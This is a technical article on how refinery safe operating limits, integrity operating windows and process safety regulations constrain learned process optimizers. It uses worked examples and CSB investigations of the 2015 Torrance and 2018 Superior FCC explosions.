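# Integrity operating windows and safe operating limits as bounds on learned process optimizers

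## What operating limits are and who sets them

Refineries and chemical plants run within limits on temperature, pressure, flow, level and composition. Some of these limits keep the product saleable, others slow the corrosion and cracking of vessels and pipes, and a few mark the point past which a fire, an explosion or a toxic release becomes a real possibility. Each plant's engineers set most of the values from design data, metallurgy and operating history. The plant keeps them in a limits register, which lists each limit, the reason for it, the response it requires and the person responsible for it.

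Most of the bounds on a learned process optimizer come from three practices. Safe operating limits are values that nobody may deliberately run the plant beyond. If the plant reaches one, a predetermined action must return it to a safe state. Integrity operating windows are limits on process variables, and exceeding them for a stated time can damage the equipment that contains the process. Management of change requires written review and approval before anyone alters the plant's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures.

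All three were developed around human operators and conventional control software. A learned optimizer is a different kind of software, which chooses set points or valve positions using a model or policy fitted to data or trained in simulation. A policy here is a rule that turns the plant's current readings into an action. A plant that installs a learned optimizer will already have a register of limits, and its engineers have to work out how far those limits restrain the new software.

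### A heater, a column and the layers that run them

A fired heater feeding a distillation column is one of the most common arrangements in a refinery. Oil flows through tubes inside a firebox, where burners heat it until part of it boils. The hot mixture enters the column, where vapour rises, liquid falls, and lighter products leave higher up than heavier ones. A condenser at the top turns vapour back into liquid, some of which returns to the column as reflux. The unit needs limits because the burners can stay lit when another part fails. If the condenser stops working, vapour accumulates and the pressure climbs, and if the oil stops flowing, the tubes overheat and can burst, releasing oil into the fire.

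Basic controllers adjust the plant second by second. Each controller reads one measurement, compares it with its set point (the temperature, pressure, flow or level it has to hold) and moves a valve to reduce the difference. One controller holds the oil flow through the heater, another adjusts the fuel to hold the temperature of the oil leaving the heater, and a third holds the column pressure. They usually run in a distributed control system, the network of computers and screens that operators use to run the plant from the control room.

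The software above them decides what the set points should be. Advanced process control has done this for decades. It moves several set points together towards an economic target within constraints, for instance by raising the feed until the heater tubes or the column reach a limit. A learned optimizer usually takes the same place, though some designs move valves directly. The distinction between the two is not sharp, because engineers also fit the models in advanced process control to plant tests. However, those models are usually small sets of response curves that an engineer can inspect one at a time, which is seldom possible with a neural network trained in a simulator.

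Operators watch over all of this. The board operator sits at the control-room console, answers alarms and can switch a controller to manual, while field operators check and move equipment outside. An alarm signals that a variable has crossed a value at which someone must act. If nobody acts, or the action fails, the safety instrumented system takes over. It consists of sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control, that shut down or isolate equipment at a set value. Plant staff call this a trip. On this unit, the system would close the fuel valves if oil flow fell too low or column pressure rose too high. The last protection is the relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open and the vapour escapes, usually to a flare.

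Engineers count these as separate layers of protection only if they are independent of each other and of the event that starts the trouble. California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, the text of that state's refinery rule, defines independence this way: the initiating event must not affect the layer, and the failure of one layer must not affect another. A learned optimizer that writes only to set points has no access to the trip or the relief valve, but it determines the process state from which the operators, the trip and the relief valve have to start.

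### The nested ranges of one variable

Column pressure has every kind of limit, so it shows how the limits nest. The illustrative figures below are for a column that its manufacturer built for 3.5 bar gauge (bar above atmospheric pressure).

| Boundary | Example, bar gauge | Meaning | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target range | 1.0 to 1.3 | Gives the best yield and energy use | Process engineers and production planners |
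| Standard limit | 1.6 | Weeks above this value would speed up corrosion at the top of the column | Corrosion or fixed equipment engineer, with the process engineer |
| Critical or safe operating limit | 2.2 | Nobody may run above this value on purpose; the operator must act at once | Operations management, with process engineering and process safety |
| Trip | 2.7 | The safety instrumented system shuts off fuel to the heater | Instrument and safety-system engineers |
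| Relief setting | 3.4 | The relief valve opens | Relief-system or pressure-equipment engineers |
| Design limit | 3.5 | The pressure for which the manufacturer built the column | Manufacturer at first, then the site's mechanical engineers |

Leaving the target range loses money or lowers product quality but breaks no safety rule. An optimizer should spend nearly all its time within this range.

The standard limit concerns equipment. In this example, a higher pressure raises the temperature at which water condenses at the top of the column, and that water absorbs acid and corrodes the steel. An hour above the limit does little harm, but a month might do significant damage. The standard limit is one of three levels of integrity operating window in API RP 584, a document from the American Petroleum Institute. According to Inspectioneering, a trade publication on equipment inspection, equipment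 typically deteriorates within hours to days past a critical limit, and over weeks to months, or the interval between planned shutdowns, past a standard limit. The third level, the informational limit, is used to track long-term damage. It is not ranked with the others in the table because crossing it calls for an engineer's attention and seldom for action by the operator. Engineers call each way in which equipment deteriorates, such as corrosion, creep or hydrogen attack, a damage mechanism, and an integrity operating window normally exists to control a particular one.

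Staff may weigh the drawbacks of staying at the current conditions only below the safe operating limit. Above it, the operator must carry out a prewritten action, which here might be cutting the heater's firing. The gap between 2.2 and 2.7 bar gives that action time to work before the trip. An excursion is any period that a variable spends outside any of its limits.

The relief setting and the design limit are close and often identical, because pressure-vessel codes generally require at least one relief valve to open at or below the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure. That pressure is close to the design pressure and sometimes slightly above it. The codes also let the pressure rise somewhat further while the valve is discharging. A column at its design limit is therefore not about to burst, but the only protection it has left in reserve is the margin in its steel.

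Other variables lack some of these steps. No device relieves temperature as a valve relieves pressure, so for the metal of the heater tubes the sequence ends with the trip and then the tubes' design temperature. For oil flow through the heater, the danger is low flow, so each successive limit is lower than the last. The order can also vary between sites. Some plants set the trip at the safe operating limit itself, which leaves the operator no time to act between the two.

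### What the US process safety rule requires

US federal law requires employers to have such limits but does not specify their values. The main rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. The version current on 13 August 2026 is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It applies to processes that hold listed chemicals above threshold quantities and, with some exceptions, to processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one location. The rule will nearly always cover a refinery heater and column.

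Paragraph (d) requires the employer to compile a written file of process safety information before any process hazard analysis, a structured team study of what can go wrong in a process and what protects against it. Under (d)(2), the file must include "safe upper and lower limits for such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions". It must also include an evaluation of the consequences of deviations, including those that affect employees' safety and health. Where the original technical information no longer exists, as may be the case for older units, the employer may develop it together with the hazard analysis. The file must also cover relief system design and safety systems such as interlocks, which (d)(3) lists under information on equipment.

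Paragraph (f) requires operating procedures to address operating limits, including the consequences of deviation and the steps required to correct or avoid it. The procedures must be consistent with the process safety information and readily accessible to the people who work on the process. The employer must review them as often as necessary to ensure they reflect current practice, and must certify every year that they are current and accurate. If a change to the plant affects the process safety information or the procedures, the management of change paragraph requires the employer to update them.

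So the same limit can appear in an engineering file with the reason for it and in a procedure with the action to take. Anyone judging how well a site did this work can start by picking a variable, such as column pressure, and comparing the two entries. It would be a finding under the rule if the values differed or if the procedure gave the limit without any steps.

The rule leaves much to the employer. It does not define "safe limit" or "operating limit", or give a method for deriving either. The words "such items as" leave the list of variables open, and the examples omit level, which matters greatly in a column. The rule does not refer to standard or critical limits, or specify how long a variable may stay past one. It also does not distinguish between set points chosen by an operator, advanced process control or a learned optimizer, and the duties fall on the employer in each case.

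### Parallel duties and their status in late 2026

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates many of the same plants to protect the public outside the fence. In 1996, it took the requirements for Program 3, the most demanding tier of processes in its risk management rule (40 CFR Part 68), from OSHA's rule, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Section 68.65 (eCFR) requires safe upper and lower limits in the same words as OSHA's rule, but the evaluation it requires of the consequences of deviations does not single out employees. Section 68.69 (eCFR, *Operating procedures*, as of 5 June 2026) repeats the duty to give operating limits, consequences and corrective steps.

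EPA is rewriting parts of this rule. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February 2026, proposes changes to amendments that the agency adopted in 2024. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported on 7 August that the comment period had closed and that a final rule was expected later in the year. The dispute is mostly about provisions other than safe limits. A later article from Mondaq lists the 2024 provisions that plants must comply with by May 2027, among them third-party audits, backup power for monitoring equipment and analyses of safer technology. The list does not include the duty to keep safe limits. A plant should still check the final text, since the proposal's stated aim is to bring EPA's rule closer to OSHA's.

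California's separate rule for refineries, section 5189.1 of its industrial safety orders, goes further than the federal text. The rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, adds levels to the list of variables that need safe upper and lower limits. It also requires equipment information to include design conditions and operating limits, and process safety information to include the results of damage mechanism reviews. Any operational change outside established safe operating limits counts as a "major change". The department's rule for plants other than refineries also requires safe upper and lower limits.

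The oil industry sued over the refinery rule, and in a 2024 settlement the state agreed to pursue changes. The California Department of Industrial Relations held a public hearing on proposed amendments on 15 January 2026, and its rulemaking page lists no effective date for them. In August, a union-backed bill to write existing worker protections into statute, Senate Bill 966, cleared a key fiscal committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026). The bill covers protections such as the right to refuse dangerous work and to take part in safety reviews. On 1 October, Gruenberg (2026), in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans*, reported that the state's standards board had rejected the refiners' looser plans. If that is right, the existing duties on limits stand, but the article appeared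 in *People's World*, which openly sides with labour, so it is best treated as provisional until the board's own record confirms it.

In Great Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 require operators of major-hazard sites to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and to run a safety management system that covers, among other things, procedures for safe operation and the management of change. The regulations do not list temperatures, pressures and flows as the American rules do. A site would normally justify its limits when showing that its measures are sufficient, which the more hazardous sites must do in a written safety report to the regulator.

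### The standing of API RP 584

API RP 584 sets out how to run a programme of integrity operating windows, which none of these rules does. It is a recommended practice (RP) from the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, whose own notice describes it as a guide. A refinery does not break the law merely by failing to consult it. The first edition came out in May 2014. A catalogue entry dates the current edition, API's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), to 1 December 2021, although Inspectioneering gives 2020.

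RP 584 can acquire some legal weight indirectly. OSHA's rule requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and to follow such practices when they inspect and test it. California's refinery rule defines the phrase to include recommended practices from recognized bodies such as API, and to exclude practices that an employer develops for internal use. An inspector could therefore cite RP 584 as evidence of good practice. How far the requirement applies to operating windows is open to argument, because the federal wording covers equipment and its inspection, whereas an operating window governs how people run the process.

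RP 584 covers less than its name suggests, because its purpose is to minimize unexpected degradation that could lead to loss of containment (the escape of process fluid). It leaves out windows for normal process control, such as those that protect product quality, and windows for other process safety purposes, such as avoiding operating errors. It also typically excludes design pressure and temperature limits, rotating machines unless a site chooses to add them, and some kinds of damage that short, unexpected upsets can cause. For the column, RP 584 covers the standard limit and some critical limits, while the target range, the trip and the relief setting come from other sources. API recommends that a site integrate its integrity windows into a common system for all operating variables and limits, but RP 584 does not provide that system.

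One of its stated goals is for the windows to produce "predictable and acceptable" degradation. Inspectioneering points out that predictable degradation is not necessarily slow. A plant operating inside every window may still be wearing out its equipment at a rate its inspectors have planned for.

### Sites use the same names for different limits

Refineries do not use these terms consistently. At a 2017 question-and-answer panel on hydroprocessing (treating oil with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure), which the refiners' trade association AFPM published, Brant Aggus of Becht Engineering described two groups among the refineries he had worked with. One group treats integrity operating windows as synonymous with safe operating limits and defines a critical limit as one that requires an immediate response from the operator. The other treats the windows as a separate category and defines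 a critical limit as one that requires a response within 24 to 48 hours.

Two registers can therefore each mark a limit on the same variable "critical", with response times that differ by a day or more. Aggus recommended that sites use the same severity levels for both kinds of limit, if only to avoid confusing operators and engineers. The categories overlap easily even in his own scheme, where a breach of maximum allowable working pressure would be a critical window alarm, although RP 584 normally excludes design limits. Johnson, of the refining company Motiva Enterprises, told the same panel that Motiva ties its integrity windows closely to its safe operating limits and monitors several layers of limits together.

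According to the panel, an operations representative, a process engineer and a fixed equipment engineer must all approve an alarm's severity at many refineries. If the site has a reliability engineer, that person tends to lead. Several refineries handle the decision through management of change, which usually adds a signature from the process safety group. When an alarm sounds, the board operator is normally the first to respond, and the system may also notify the engineers by text or email. Aggus thought engineers should follow informational alarms with their own tools, since board operators tend to see them as a nuisance.

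These are the impressions of two practitioners from one part of refining, and they are nine years old, but they are reason enough to ask, before reading any limits register, what the site has committed to do under each label and how soon. An engineer who copies the register into an optimizer's constraints needs to know this too.

### Human recoverability

Every limit described so far is a value of a variable. Human recoverability is instead whether the operators on shift, with the displays and time they have, could bring the plant from its present state to a safe one. It depends on the crew as well as the plant. An experienced crew on a quiet afternoon may be able to recover a column at a given pressure when an understaffed crew in the middle of the night could not.

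It also depends on time to limit, which is how long a variable takes to reach its limit after a disturbance if nobody acts. Suppose part of the condenser fails while the column is at 1.3 bar, inside its target range. The pressure might take twenty minutes to reach the safe operating limit if the heater was at moderate load and the condenser had spare capacity, but only four minutes if the heater was at full load and the condenser was already at capacity. The pressure reading before the failure and the entry in the register would be the same in both cases.

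Crews have long experience of running near constraints, because advanced process control also pushes a unit against them. They have usually had years to learn how the unit behaves there, often in much the same region where earlier crews ran it by hand. A learned optimizer can hold the plant where its crew has never run it. Each variable may be within its own limits while the combination is new, such as less air to the burners, a hotter heater outlet, less reflux and a higher feed rate. If the optimizer then fails or an operator switches it off, the crew takes over a plant whose responses they have not learned, perhaps during the disturbance that caused the failure.

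An unfamiliar state is not necessarily dangerous. An optimizer might find a way of running the plant that stays further from every limit than the crew's usual practice did, and the register alone would not show whether it had. Three requirements in OSHA's rule come closest to addressing whether a crew can handle unfamiliar states: the hazard analysis must address human factors, employers must train operators in the operating procedures, with a refresher at least every three years, and the procedures must assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. None of these requires an employer to show that the crew could recover the plant from the states in which it actually runs.

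## Setting safe operating limits

OSHA's rule gives no method for deriving a safe operating limit, so each site must choose its own method. The process hazard analysis is a natural starting point. Slides by North West Redwater Partnership, whose Sturgeon refinery is in Alberta, Canada, describe how one site turned its analysis into a register.

Sturgeon uses the usual definition of a safe operating limit and adds that normal troubleshooting ends there. Below the limit, an operator may check for a faulty sensor, send someone to look at a valve, or try a different set point. At the limit, the operator or an automatic system carries out the written action, even if nobody knows the cause yet.

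### From a hazard to a number

Sturgeon's process engineers began with two kinds of study from the refinery's design stage. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the process section by section, asking what could push each variable too high or too low and what would happen then. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates whether the independent protections make each serious scenario unlikely enough. The engineers searched these studies for scenarios in which process fluid could escape and seriously harm people. By that criterion, a scenario that would only spoil the product or damage a pump does not need a safe operating limit.

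They then tied each limit to the primary safeguard or action that prevents the release. This means finding the variable that shows the safeguard is needed, and the value at which it must act. In the distillation column example, the condenser might fail, the safeguard might be to cut the heater's firing, and the variable might be column pressure. The pressure will keep rising for a while after the cut because the heater is still hot, so the limit has to be far enough below the 2.7 bar trip for the rise to stop before reaching it. Column pressure is a better choice than the flow of cooling water to the condenser because it rises whether the condenser has lost its water, become fouled or filled with gas that will not condense.

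Most of Sturgeon's limits are values that already trigger a response, such as a relief valve opening, the safety instrumented system acting, or a second, more urgent alarm calling for operator action. Others are laboratory results outside specified limits. Reusing an existing value saves work, and the value is usually based on a calculation. But if the limit is also the trip or relief setting, the operator needs an earlier alarm, often called a pre-alarm, to intervene in time.

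The hazard studies will not identify every hazard, so Sturgeon also considered operating experience, industry best practice and recommendations from the process licensor, the company that designed the technology and licensed its use. A licensor has usually seen the same process go wrong at other sites. Operating experience needs more care, because a crew may have often run at a certain value without an accident only because the conditions that would make it dangerous have not arisen yet.

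Next, the engineer writes down what happens if the variable passes the limit and how the operator must respond. The response must be an action the operator can take. Nair (2019), in *Use of Design Operating Window (DOW) Violation Monitoring Tool*, describes a database of limits at SAPREF, a crude oil refinery in South Africa, that separates variables the panel operator can control from those the operator cannot. Each controllable variable has an operator action, while engineers analyse violations of the others for their effect on the equipment. A safe operating limit on a variable the operator cannot control needs an automatic safeguard.

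Each limit needs an owner. At Sturgeon the owner is the unit's process engineer, and each unit's register is part of its safeguarding manual. The pressure equipment integrity engineers manage the integrity operating windows separately, and the site reviews the two sets of limits together to find gaps and overlaps. Any change to a safe operating limit must go through management of change.

For the column, a complete entry might look like this (the values are invented):

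| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variable and mode | Column pressure, normal operation |
| Safe operating limit | 2.2 bar gauge, high |
| Scenario | Condenser fails while the heater is firing |
| Consequence | Pressure reaches the trip and then the relief valve; if both fail, the column could rupture and release flammable vapour |
| Required response | Cut heater firing to minimum at once; shut the heater down if the pressure is still rising two minutes later |
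| Pre-alarm | 1.8 bar gauge |
| Owner | Unit process engineer |

### The Sturgeon register

Sturgeon's engineers set 645 limits: 142 for the crude unit, 181 for the residue hydrocracker (which breaks down the heaviest oil with hydrogen), 84 for the gas oil hydrocracker, 74 for light ends and 164 for utilities. North West Redwater Partnership acknowledged that the registers were generally larger than anticipated, given the original criteria and the discretion left to each unit's engineers.

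A long register isn't necessarily bad, but every entry has a response that someone must keep current and operators must know. Utilities, which usually means steam, cooling water, air and similar services, surprisingly have more limits than the crude unit. This may be because their failure can endanger many units at once, or because their engineers applied the criteria more generously. A reviewer could find out by picking twenty utilities entries and checking which release of process fluid each one prevents.

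The site also found that some limits had no pre-alarm in the distributed control system. Where such a limit coincides with a trip, the operator's first warning may be the trip itself. North West Redwater Partnership concluded that it needed to revalidate and reconcile the registers using two years of operating data.

Control-room operators check the limits on their shift rounds, and the site also monitors them in PI, a database of the plant's readings over time. Each day someone reviews a summary from PI and verifies any excursion, since a faulty sensor can produce a false one. Staff record every verified excursion as an incident, even if it caused no damage or coincided with another event such as a trip or a relief valve lifting. Leadership receives weekly and monthly reports.

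### Working out the alarm setting

A pre-alarm is useful only if it sounds early enough. Suppose a variable rises at a steady rate after a failure. By the time the crew has stopped the rise, the variable has climbed by that rate multiplied by the total response time. To stay within the limit, the alarm has to be at least that far below it:

**alarm = limit − rate of rise × (detection + diagnosis + action + process lag)**

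Detection is the time the operator takes to notice the alarm. Diagnosis is the time needed to work out what is wrong and what to do. Action includes any time a field operator spends walking to a valve. Process lag is the delay between the action and the end of the rise. For a low limit, the engineer uses the rate of fall and adds the result to the limit.

A hypothetical vessel has a limit of 20 bar, and its pressure rises at 0.2 bar per minute after a loss of cooling. The operator needs two minutes to notice the alarm, five to diagnose the problem and three to act, and the pressure keeps rising for five minutes after that. Over these 15 minutes the pressure rises by 3 bar, so the alarm must be set no higher than 17 bar. In practice, the engineer would set it slightly lower to allow for sensor error.

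Some sites use a simpler rule. At SAPREF, according to Nair, the early warning comes 5% before the limit for every variable. On the invented vessel that would be 19 bar, which gives the crew five minutes for a response that takes fifteen. On a slow variable, the same 5% can keep the warning on almost constantly. In one of Nair's examples, superheated steam with a limit of 475 degrees had spent 937 minutes, more than 15 hours, in the warning band. Operators are unlikely to keep treating such a warning as urgent.

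The rate of rise is often the hardest term to choose. It should be the fastest credible rise among the scenarios that rely on the operator, and it changes with the plant's load. In the earlier column example, the pressure climbed 0.9 bar to its limit in twenty minutes at moderate load and in four minutes at full load. If the rise is steady, those rates are 0.045 and 0.225 bar per minute, so the pre-alarm at 1.8 bar gives nearly nine minutes' warning at moderate load and less than two at full load.

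If the crew needs five minutes to respond, the alarm for full load would have to be set at about 1.1 bar. That is inside the target range of 1.0 to 1.3 bar, so the alarm would sound during normal operation. The engineers would then have to automate the response or restrict the load. A learned optimizer that sets the load also affects how long the operators have to respond.

### Limits for each mode of operation

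Each safe operating limit applies to a particular scenario, and the scenarios change when the plant leaves normal operation. During start-up, shutdown or standby, flows stop or reverse, some equipment is cold, and safeguards that work at full rate may not work at all. *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022), an investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), cites studies by I. M. Duguid which found that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in such transitions, but that about half of major process safety incidents happen during them.

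OSHA's rule requires operating procedures and limits for each operating phase, including temporary operations. A register that lists one value per variable without naming the phase probably covers only normal operation. Two explosions in the same kind of refinery unit, three years apart, show why each phase needs its own limits.

### Torrance, 2015

A fluid catalytic cracking (FCC) unit turns heavy oil into gasoline using a hot, powdery catalyst. The catalyst circulates between a reactor, where it cracks the oil, and a regenerator, where air burns off its carbon deposits. The reactor and the distillation column it feeds (the main column) contain hydrocarbons. The regenerator and the equipment after it contain air and combustion gas. If hydrocarbons and air mix, they can explode.

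At ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, the combustion gas passed through an expander, a turbine that helped drive the air blower, and then through an electrostatic precipitator. The precipitator removed catalyst dust with charged plates and sparked in normal use. According to the CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), the expander's vibration reached a high limit on 16 February 2015, and the control system put the unit into a standby mode that ExxonMobil called Safe Park. The oil feed stopped, the slide valves between the reactor and regenerator closed, and steam flowed into the reactor. Hydrocarbons remained in the main column, and the precipitator stayed on.

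ExxonMobil relied on two safeguards to keep the hydrocarbons away from the air. A layer of catalyst on top of the closed slide valve was supposed to plug the path from the reactor to the regenerator. Steam was supposed to keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the main column, so hydrocarbons could not flow back from the column. The company had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for operating in it. It had not established safe operating limits for this mode or when operators had to shut the unit down completely.

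The plug did not form because the abrasive catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches of the valve over six years of use. The catalyst level fell below the reactor's lowest sensor within nine minutes. Operators tried four times to restart the expander and failed, so managers decided to open it for inspection. The piping did not allow the usual isolation from the rest of the unit, so managers reused a variance, a management-approved departure from the refinery's safety requirements, that engineers had written for a similar job in 2012.

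One manager took the variance to five others individually for approval, and none of them considered whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012. The variance called for at least 2,000 pounds of steam an hour to the reactor. ExxonMobil had never done an analysis to support that figure.

On the morning of 18 February, steam was escaping from a flange that workers had opened at the expander outlet, so they could not safely fit the metal plate to seal it. The escaping steam meant that the slide valve was leaking and had no catalyst on top of it. A manager's meeting notes include the question "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?", but the work continued. To let workers reach the flange, the shift supervisor had the console supervisor reduce the steam to the riser, the pipe in which the cracking takes place. By 7:16 the flow had fallen from about 20,000 to 7,500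 pounds an hour.

The reactor was still receiving about 18,000 pounds of steam an hour from all sources, nine times the minimum in the variance. One operator told CSB that he had asked whether the minimum should be a lot higher. His supervisor had answered that the engineers had looked at it.

Meanwhile, a leaking heat exchanger was letting light naphtha into the main column. This had raised the column's pressure to about double its 2012 value. With less steam, the reactor's pressure fell below the column's, and hydrocarbons flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve to the air side. A maintenance supervisor's gas monitor sounded at 8:07. At about 8:40 several more went off, and operators began to evacuate the unit. They raised the riser steam to 35,000 pounds an hour, but the hydrocarbons were already flowing toward the precipitator, which exploded at 8:48.

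Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries from running from the area. A large piece of debris landed close to tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. ISHN's *CSB IDs cause of 2015 ExxonMobil refinery explosion* (2017), an article in a workplace safety magazine, reports that higher fuel prices cost California drivers an estimated $2.4 billion.

The comparison with 2012 shows why a past success is weak evidence that a limit is safe. Riser steam was slightly lower then, at about 7,000 pounds an hour, and nothing went wrong, but that time the catalyst plug had formed. CSB could not determine from the plant data whether the steam had kept the reactor's pressure above the column's even in 2012, so the plug may have been the only safeguard that worked.

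CSB also criticized the choice of variables. ExxonMobil judged whether there was a catalyst plug by the position of the slide valve, and whether the reactor pressure was high enough by the flow of steam. Neither variable measures the safeguard directly. A closed valve can leak, and the steam needed depends on the pressure in the column. CSB suggested measuring the catalyst level and the pressure difference between reactor and column, with a full shutdown, automatic or by required operator action, if the difference fell below a minimum. An existing instrument could have revealed the missing catalyst, but management was not watching it. The main column's pressure sensors could not have shown when the reactor's pressure fell below the column's.

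A limit on the pressure difference would have worked regardless of what raised the column's pressure. This matters because the CSB thought a typical hazard analysis could easily miss the effect of the leaking exchanger. The refinery's own studies had also missed the difference between operating modes. In a 2006 hazard analysis, the refinery recognized that flammable vapour might reach the precipitator, and it fitted carbon monoxide analysers in response. Its staff assumed that any hydrocarbons would partly burn on the way and produce carbon monoxide, but in Safe Park the regenerator was not hot enough to burn them.

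Without shutdown criteria, the people trying to restart the unit had to decide whether to stay in Safe Park. CSB noted that restarting from Safe Park is quicker than restarting from a complete shutdown, and that ExxonMobil believed shutting down could be more hazardous for its staff. That belief had some basis, because a shutdown is also a transition. But ExxonMobil should have weighed the two risks before the event, when engineers could have calculated a limit. California's workplace safety regulator cited ExxonMobil for having no Safe Park procedure and proposed a penalty of $7,200. CSB's *Status Change Summary* reports that the refinery's next owner wrote a Safe Park procedure, confirmed that steam would provide a suitable pressure barrier, and changed the control logic so that the precipitator switches off if the main air blower stops.

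### Superior, 2018

On 26 April 2018, less than a year after CSB published its Torrance report, an FCC unit exploded at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin. Operators were shutting the unit down for planned maintenance, and this time air flowed into the hydrocarbons.

The licensor, UOP, describes how to prevent this in its general operating manual. Operators use steam to raise the reactor's pressure above the main column's and about 2 psi above the regenerator's. Steam then flows out of the reactor in both directions and keeps the air and hydrocarbons apart. Husky's shutdown procedure instead had operators keep the regenerator at a higher pressure than the reactor, which pushed air towards the hydrocarbons. UOP had given the refinery its guidance when it designed the unit in about 1960. According to CSB, Husky had gone at least 25 years without a technical review of the unit's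 procedures by its process engineers, the licensor or outside consultants.

The unit had limits on the pressure difference across the slide valves. Alarms sounded at about 3.3 psi and 2.8 psi, and at 2 psi the control system began to close the valves automatically. These settings guarded against reverse flow while catalyst was circulating. During the shutdown, operators closed the valves early on, and safety then depended on the reactor's pressure relative to the equipment on either side. Husky had not established this pressure safeguard and relied entirely on the closed valves, one of which had worn badly during five years of operation.

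Air passed through the worn valve for about four hours. A compressor that was still running sent it from the main column into two vessels full of flammable gas, where it accumulated until the vessels exploded at 9:58. CSB calculated that about 0.2% of the air entering the regenerator would have been enough to create an explosive mixture. Thirty-six workers sought medical attention, debris punctured an asphalt tank whose contents caught fire, and the city evacuated 2,507 residents. Property damage was about $550 million.

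At the time, the two vessels were at about 166 psi gauge, and one of them normally ran at about 190, so pressure limits alone would have given no sign of danger. Oxygen concentration was the variable that mattered, and Husky was not monitoring it. The board operator, who was shutting the unit down for the first time, told investigators he had stopped worrying about an erratic catalyst level because all the temperatures looked good.

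ExxonMobil had no established limits for standby, and Husky's written pressure target for shutdown was reversed. Comparing the procedure with the licensor's manual would have exposed the error. CSB recommended that the refinery monitor critical flows, pressures, pressure differences and catalyst levels, and document the consequences of operating outside the limits for transient operation and the corrective actions to take. Most of these safeguards depend on people. CSB noted that in most FCC units, no automatic response occurs if operators cannot reach the target pressure differences. The limits therefore have to leave operators enough time to act.

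### How to spot a poor limit

A reviewer can find many poor limits without recalculating them. One warning sign is a limit with no stated consequence, because nobody can tell whether it prevents a rupture or an off-specification product, or whether relaxing it would be reasonable. The consequence must also match the operating mode. ExxonMobil's review of the Torrance slide valve correctly identified erosion but listed only a financial consequence, because it considered only normal operation.

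The reviewer should check the response listed in the register just as carefully. "Investigate" or "inform the engineer" is troubleshooting, which should end before a variable reaches a safe operating limit. The reviewer can ask an operator on shift what they would do at the limit and compare the answer with the register.

The response specified for a limit may be sensible, but operators may not have time to carry it out. The time available is the gap between the alarm and the limit divided by the fastest credible rate of rise. The reviewer can compare this with the time a crew takes in a drill. If there is no pre-alarm, or nobody knows the rate, the site cannot show that the operator's response would work.

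The last sign is a value that exactly matches the equipment's design sheet. SAPREF uses design values deliberately. Nair argues that starting with the design limits and working inwards let the site concentrate on its biggest problems, and reports that pressure violations fell from 150 in 2013 to 32 in 2016. Such limits are useful for checking whether equipment has exceeded its design conditions, but they alert an operator late. SAPREF has traditionally set its relief valves at the design pressure, so a valve should open just as the pressure reaches the limit. Design temperatures are usually based on the expected operating temperature, and only some equipment can withstand exceeding them.

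A design value also covers only what the vessel can withstand, not what might react inside it. The two vessels that exploded at Superior had a design pressure of 250 psi gauge and were at about two-thirds of that pressure when they failed.

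## Setting integrity operating windows

A vessel can also fail well below its design pressure because corrosion or cracking has weakened the steel. Safe operating limits give little protection against this, since the pressure and temperature may look normal until the vessel fails. An engineer therefore starts setting an integrity operating window by identifying how the process could damage the metal over hours, months or years.

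RP 584 explains how to set integrity operating windows and lists variables for some example process units, but API does not claim to name every window a plant might need.

### From a damage mechanism to a variable

The site first assembles a team. *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program* calls for specialists in mechanical, corrosion, reliability and materials engineering. Its author, Russ Davis, also suggests that companies bring in an outside provider, but he has an interest in that advice because he works for Mistras Group, which sells such services. *Managing Asset Integrity Risk by Integration of Integrity Operating Windows (IOW)* (Davis, 2024) adds plant personnel to the team. They are hard to replace because operators can tell a corrosion engineer, who knows what a stream does to steel, whether the stream still has the composition shown on the drawings.

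The team lists every damage mechanism that could credibly affect each piece of equipment in the unit. To keep the list manageable, engineers group equipment and piping that have similar materials, operating conditions and damage mechanisms, and mark each group in its own colour on the process flow diagram. One ammonia system in Davis's 2024 article has four mechanisms: cracking of carbon steel by ammonia, corrosion by ammonium chloride salts, cracking of stainless steel by chlorides, and corrosion under insulation. Each has different causes. Salt corrosion depends on the concentration of the salts and the temperature. Corrosion under insulation can occur when the metal is between 10 and 350 °F, whatever is flowing inside.

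Next, the team finds the variables that drive each mechanism. Instruments may already measure some of them, such as temperature, while others require a laboratory sample or a calculation from several readings. The specialists check the plant's drawings for existing instruments and specify a new one wherever none gives the reading they need.

The concentration of ammonium bisulfide shows how complicated a single variable can be. A hydrotreater uses hydrogen to remove impurities from oil, turning nitrogen and sulfur into ammonia and hydrogen sulfide. As the gas leaving the reactor cools, the two combine into this salt, which can block the tubes of the air cooler, so the plant injects water to wash it out. The salty water corrodes carbon steel, and corrodes it faster when it is more concentrated or flows more quickly. Engineers usually calculate the concentration because they can't easily sample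 the water inside the tubes.

Suppose the reactor removes 100 kg of nitrogen an hour and the plant injects 6,000 kg of wash water an hour. Ammonium bisulfide weighs about 3.65 times as much as the nitrogen in it, so if all the nitrogen ends up as this salt, the water carries 365 kg of it an hour, a concentration of 5.7% by weight. If the feed rate rises by a fifth and the wash water stays the same, the concentration rises to 6.8%. This would exceed a limit of 6% even though the feed rate and the water flow could each be within their own limits. The operator would need about 14% more wash water to get back inside the window.

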